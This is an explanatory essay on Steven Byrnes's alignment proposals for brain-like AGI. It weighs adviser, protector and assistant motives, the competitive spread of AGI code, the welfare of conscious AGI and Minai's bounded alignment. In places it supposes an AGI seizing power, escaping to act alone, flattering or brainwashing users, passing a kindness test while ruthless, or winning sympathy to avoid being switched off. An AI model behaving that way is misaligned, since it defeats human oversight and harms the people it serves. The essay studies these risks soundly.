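An AGI with kind drives could still want to spend its time in very different ways. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* compares several possible motives using three tests. Programmers must be able to write code that produces the motive, the AGI must help protect the world from dangerous AGIs within months, and people must be willing to go along with the plan.

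A lot of useful work fails the second test. Byrnes would be pleased if one company safely used its AGI to cure cancer and another safely used its own to prove theorems, but neither would stop a third company from building a dangerous one. In his view, somebody will eventually build an AGI that seizes power unless somebody else has used one to prevent this.

| What the AGI wants | Can programmers build it? | Would it protect the world in time? | Would people accept it? |
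|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth-seeking adviser**: to understand the situation and tell people about it | Perhaps; Byrnes has a vague idea how | Only if people believe it and act | Probably |
| **Autonomous protector**: to stop dangerous AGIs by itself | Harder than the adviser | Yes, if it is competent | Perhaps, depending on how it is described |
| **Obedient assistant**: to help people with whatever they are doing | Harder than the adviser; tends towards flattery | Only if its users are working on the problem | Probably, though Byrnes does not discuss this |

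The adviser would do roughly what Byrnes does now, but better and perhaps a hundred times faster. It could read every book and website but not change them, and it would tell people what it expected to happen and what they could do about it. People would need to have solved most of the alignment problem before they could trust it, so it could help with alignment only on narrow questions, such as how a new technology might upset its own values.

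Byrnes thinks this plan would be easy to accept. Even someone who considers human extinction a silly worry might be curious what an honest AGI thought about it. He also finds that many people like the idea of giving an AGI human-like drives, sometimes including those who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

He expects the plan to fail mainly because people wouldn't take the advice. He believes that only a drastic and unpopular step could protect the world quickly enough, and that people would be under great pressure to put it off. The adviser might win more trust by first making correct forecasts or solving mathematical problems. Being very persuasive would also help, but a very persuasive AGI could talk people into bad ideas as well as good ones.

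The adviser could also be wrong or have no answer. Byrnes admits that people with his own truth-loving temperament disagree with each other about many things. The adviser might even have to do dangerous research to find out what a hostile AGI could do with the results, in which case Byrnes would have it explain this and let people decide. It would also have to care about the future enough not to neglect what was important, but not so much that it would escape and deal with the problem itself.

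The autonomous protector would be built to stop anyone from creating a dangerous AGI, and Byrnes is fairly confident that it could. He hopes it would then hand control of the future back to people, perhaps after giving them a long time to think about what they wanted, but the AGI would decide whether to do so. It would face more unfamiliar situations than an adviser would, and its idea of a good future would have to be almost exactly right, because nobody could overrule it.

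He thinks programmers might agree to build a protector because "an AGI that wants a great future" sounds attractive and many of them wouldn't expect it to take over. That may be enough to get the protector built, but it is a poor kind of public acceptance because it depends on people not understanding what they are accepting.

The obedient assistant has the opposite problem, since most people would ask it for help with their ordinary work. It would protect the world only if the right people happened to be using it. Byrnes also doubts that programmers could make its helpfulness sincere. An AGI that wanted approval now would flatter its user, and one that wanted approval eventually might brainwash her. An AGI that took pride in being helpful, in the usual sense, would still be too polite to keep telling her she was wrong, and one that did keep telling her would be the adviser already discussed.

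He also considered giving an AGI one engineering problem, such as scanning human brains so that people could live as software. The AGI would have at most a couple of years and might have to invent tiny robots that could enter a brain and map trillions of connections. He thinks this is a long shot, and an adviser could recommend it anyway if it were sensible.

Byrnes's preference for the adviser over the protector is less obvious than it looks. Suppose programmers have a 50 per cent chance of making an honest adviser, an honest adviser has an 80 per cent chance of finding a good plan, and people have a 25 per cent chance of carrying it out in time. These figures are invented, but together they give a 10 per cent chance of success:

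0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1

A protector would then be the better choice if programmers had more than a 10 per cent chance of getting its values right, since it would not have to persuade anybody. But this comparison assumes Byrnes is right that there would be little time. If people had several years, they could ignore an adviser at first and listen to it later, but they could never dismiss a protector with bad values. Anyone unsure about his scenario therefore has more reason than Byrnes to prefer the adviser.

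### AGIs that other people build

Byrnes sets a demanding test because he expects many people to be able to build an AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that training a brain-like AGI from scratch would take about as much computing power as a single gaming graphics card, a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could do it once they knew how.

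Knowledge of how to build brain-like AGI would probably spread quickly, because almost everyone Byrnes knows of who is working towards it is committed to publishing ideas and code openly. They include LeCun, Sutton, Hawkins and his own employer, Astera. He says the great majority of them either dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it would easily be removed by some plan that he considers inadequate. Astera pays for a few people to work on safety, but not all of its researchers who are trying to build brain-like AGI share his concern. He asks readers who do share it not to start a more careful project of their own, because OpenAI and several other companies began that way and he thinks they made things worse.

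Open publication would also help a good reward function to spread. But anyone who downloaded the code for a kind AGI could delete the parts that made it kind, and some companies might have a reason to. For example, a delivery company might have an AGI considerate enough to tell customers when they would be better off buying elsewhere. If this company grew by 3 per cent a month and a less scrupulous rival of the same size grew by 5 per cent, the rival would be more than three times as large after five years. Byrnes expects competition to favour selfish AGIs over generous ones. It would also favour AGIs with less human supervision, because waiting for people to approve each step is slow.

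Kindness can also be good for business, because customers return to companies they trust and laws punish some kinds of selfishness. Byrnes agrees that AGIs would at first behave well for these reasons, but he thinks they would stop once they no longer needed people's help.

Some people hope that groups of sincerely kind AGIs would do better than groups whose members kept betraying each other. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* replies that, as Soares also argued, agents could cooperate without kindness, and copies of the same AGI could do so especially closely by sharing their knowledge and memories. It adds that competition can favour kind AGIs only if somebody has built one. Evolution tried out a vast number of innate drives over many generations, but Byrnes says programmers could never afford millions of large training runs.

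This second reply fits awkwardly with his belief that one graphics card could train an AGI, since a company with a large data centre might then be able to try many reward functions. The company would still need a way to tell which of the resulting AGIs were kind, and a ruthless AGI that understood the test could pass it.

### What people might owe a human-like AGI

Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious, whatever drives they have and even if their designers try to prevent it. Many philosophers would disagree, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. But if he is right, the AGIs' welfare matters, and some methods that would make them safer for people look harder to justify ethically.

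Repeated training would remain a problem. If each attempt gives an AGI 20 years of experience and the programmers discard 50 attempts before they are satisfied, they will have created and ended 50 conscious lives totaling a thousand years. Confinement would also be hard on an AGI used as an adviser. If it thought a hundred times faster than a human and its owners took a week to consider its advice, the wait would feel like nearly two years.

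The choice of drives also affects how much the AGI could suffer. If programmers copied biology closely and gave the AGI its own version of distress, its sympathy might be more reliable, but it would also have more ways to suffer. If they only labelled its concept of other people's distress, it might suffer less. Leaving out loneliness, as Byrnes plans to, would probably be kinder to the AGI too. But he would keep the wish for approval, and disapproval can presumably hurt an agent that wants approval.

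Some people object that choosing an AGI's reward function would violate its autonomy. Byrnes replies that evolution set ours before we were born, and that people can still be free. He adds that a programmer starts with an empty file and has to write something, so there is no natural set of drives the AGI would otherwise have had. This answers the objection to choosing drives at all, but it doesn't show that every choice is fair. Unlike evolution, a company has interests, and it might design an AGI that was delighted to work for it without pay.

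Yudkowsky argued in 2008 against creating conscious AIs before people know what they are doing. Byrnes mentions, without endorsing it, the opposing argument that if an AGI is going to replace humanity anyway, it might be better for it to be conscious, so that somebody is left to enjoy the universe. He thinks AGIs with human-like drives might in that case be preferable to those with goals their designers installed, because they would have a better chance of carrying on something people value.

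Whether or not AGIs are conscious, Byrnes expects many people to care about those that have charm and animated faces, and he expects support for AGI rights to grow. Public sympathy could protect AGIs that deserve it, but it could also make a dangerous AGI harder to switch off, particularly one that was good at winning sympathy.

### Well-behaved people and trained animals

Most of these plans require an AGI to behave extremely well, which Minai thinks is too much to ask. He proposes *bounded alignment*, which means that an AGI's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. He thinks people should expect no more from an AGI than from well-behaved humans and trained animals. He takes the name from bounded rationality, the idea that people make good-enough decisions because they lack the time and information to make perfect ones.

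Minai argues that the abilities that make an agent useful would also allow it to deceive and disobey. A robot waiter, for example, would have to deal with a spilled tray, a lost child and a customer who changes his mind, often without asking anyone. It would need autonomy, imagination and the ability to keep learning. Minai concludes that designers have to give up some safety to get a useful agent, so perfect alignment is impossible.

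Minai is right that a capable agent will be able to do harm, but it won't necessarily want to. A surgeon knows many ways to kill a patient, and that knowledge makes her patients safer. Minai also thinks that any generally intelligent agent will have a drive for self-preservation that gives rise to others, including a drive to seek dominance. Byrnes would deny that a drive for dominance has to be built in, since programmers can choose most of an AGI's drives, although instrumental convergence might still lead the AGI to seek power. So he and Minai disagree partly about whether a designer can give the AGI other motives that outweigh any reason to seek power.

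An agent that can copy itself may need to be far more reliable than "almost always acceptable." Suppose 99.99 per cent of an agent's decisions are acceptable. At that rate, a person who makes a hundred decisions a day that affect others will make an unacceptable one about every hundred days, which her friends can probably forgive. A million copies of an AGI, each working a hundred times faster than she does, will make ten billion such decisions a day, about a million of them unacceptable.

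The mistakes would also tend to happen together, because every copy would have the same weaknesses. The standard also doesn't take into account how serious a bad decision is. Most people would call a dog well behaved if it bit the postman only once in ten years, but an AGI that seized power that often would not be well behaved.

Minai mentions that AGIs could easily copy their minds, but he doesn't raise the standard to account for this. A stricter standard may be impossible to meet, but that would be a reason not to build such an agent, or not to let it copy itself, rather than a reason to think the lower standard is safe. He seems to recognise this, since he ends by saying that people must either live with the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

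*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* lowers the requirement in another way, by arguing that an AI's motives don't have to resemble a person's as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI gets an opportunity to go rogue. Designers could then concentrate on a few dangerous situations and worry less about whether the AI had anything like compassion. This is a better standard than Minai's for preventing catastrophes, because it judges an AI by the decisions that matter most. But running more copies of the AI would create more of these situations, and the essay accepts that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives permitted.

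### If AGI is not brain-like

Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop more or less continuously into superintelligence. He disagrees, but says he could be wrong and encourages others to plan for that possibility.

*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) came about because the interviewer had tried the latest version of Claude Code, a programming agent based on a language model. It had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Its growing ability is some evidence against Byrnes's forecast that language models will level off before they become AGI. Its friendliness doesn't favor either side, because Byrnes also expects language models to behave fairly well as long as they mostly imitate people.

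If language models do become AGI, much of the neuroscience in his proposal will have little direct use. A language model already has detailed concepts of people and their feelings before anyone rewards it, so it needs neither innate face and voice detectors to identify people nor a childhood of videos and conversation. Developers might still get general ideas from human drives about what to reward, but they wouldn't be copying a brain circuit.

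The comparison of motives would remain much more relevant. Developers of any powerful AI have to decide whether it should give honest advice, act on its own judgement or do as its users ask, and assistants based on language models can also flatter people. Copying would also remain a problem, since it is easy to run a second copy of a language model.

However, Byrnes's deadline depends heavily on his assumption about the brain. If building an AGI took an enormous data centre instead of a graphics card, far fewer groups could do it, and governments would have a better chance of finding them and agreeing on limits. An adviser would then have more time to show that its forecasts were reliable, and people could take longer over an unpopular decision.
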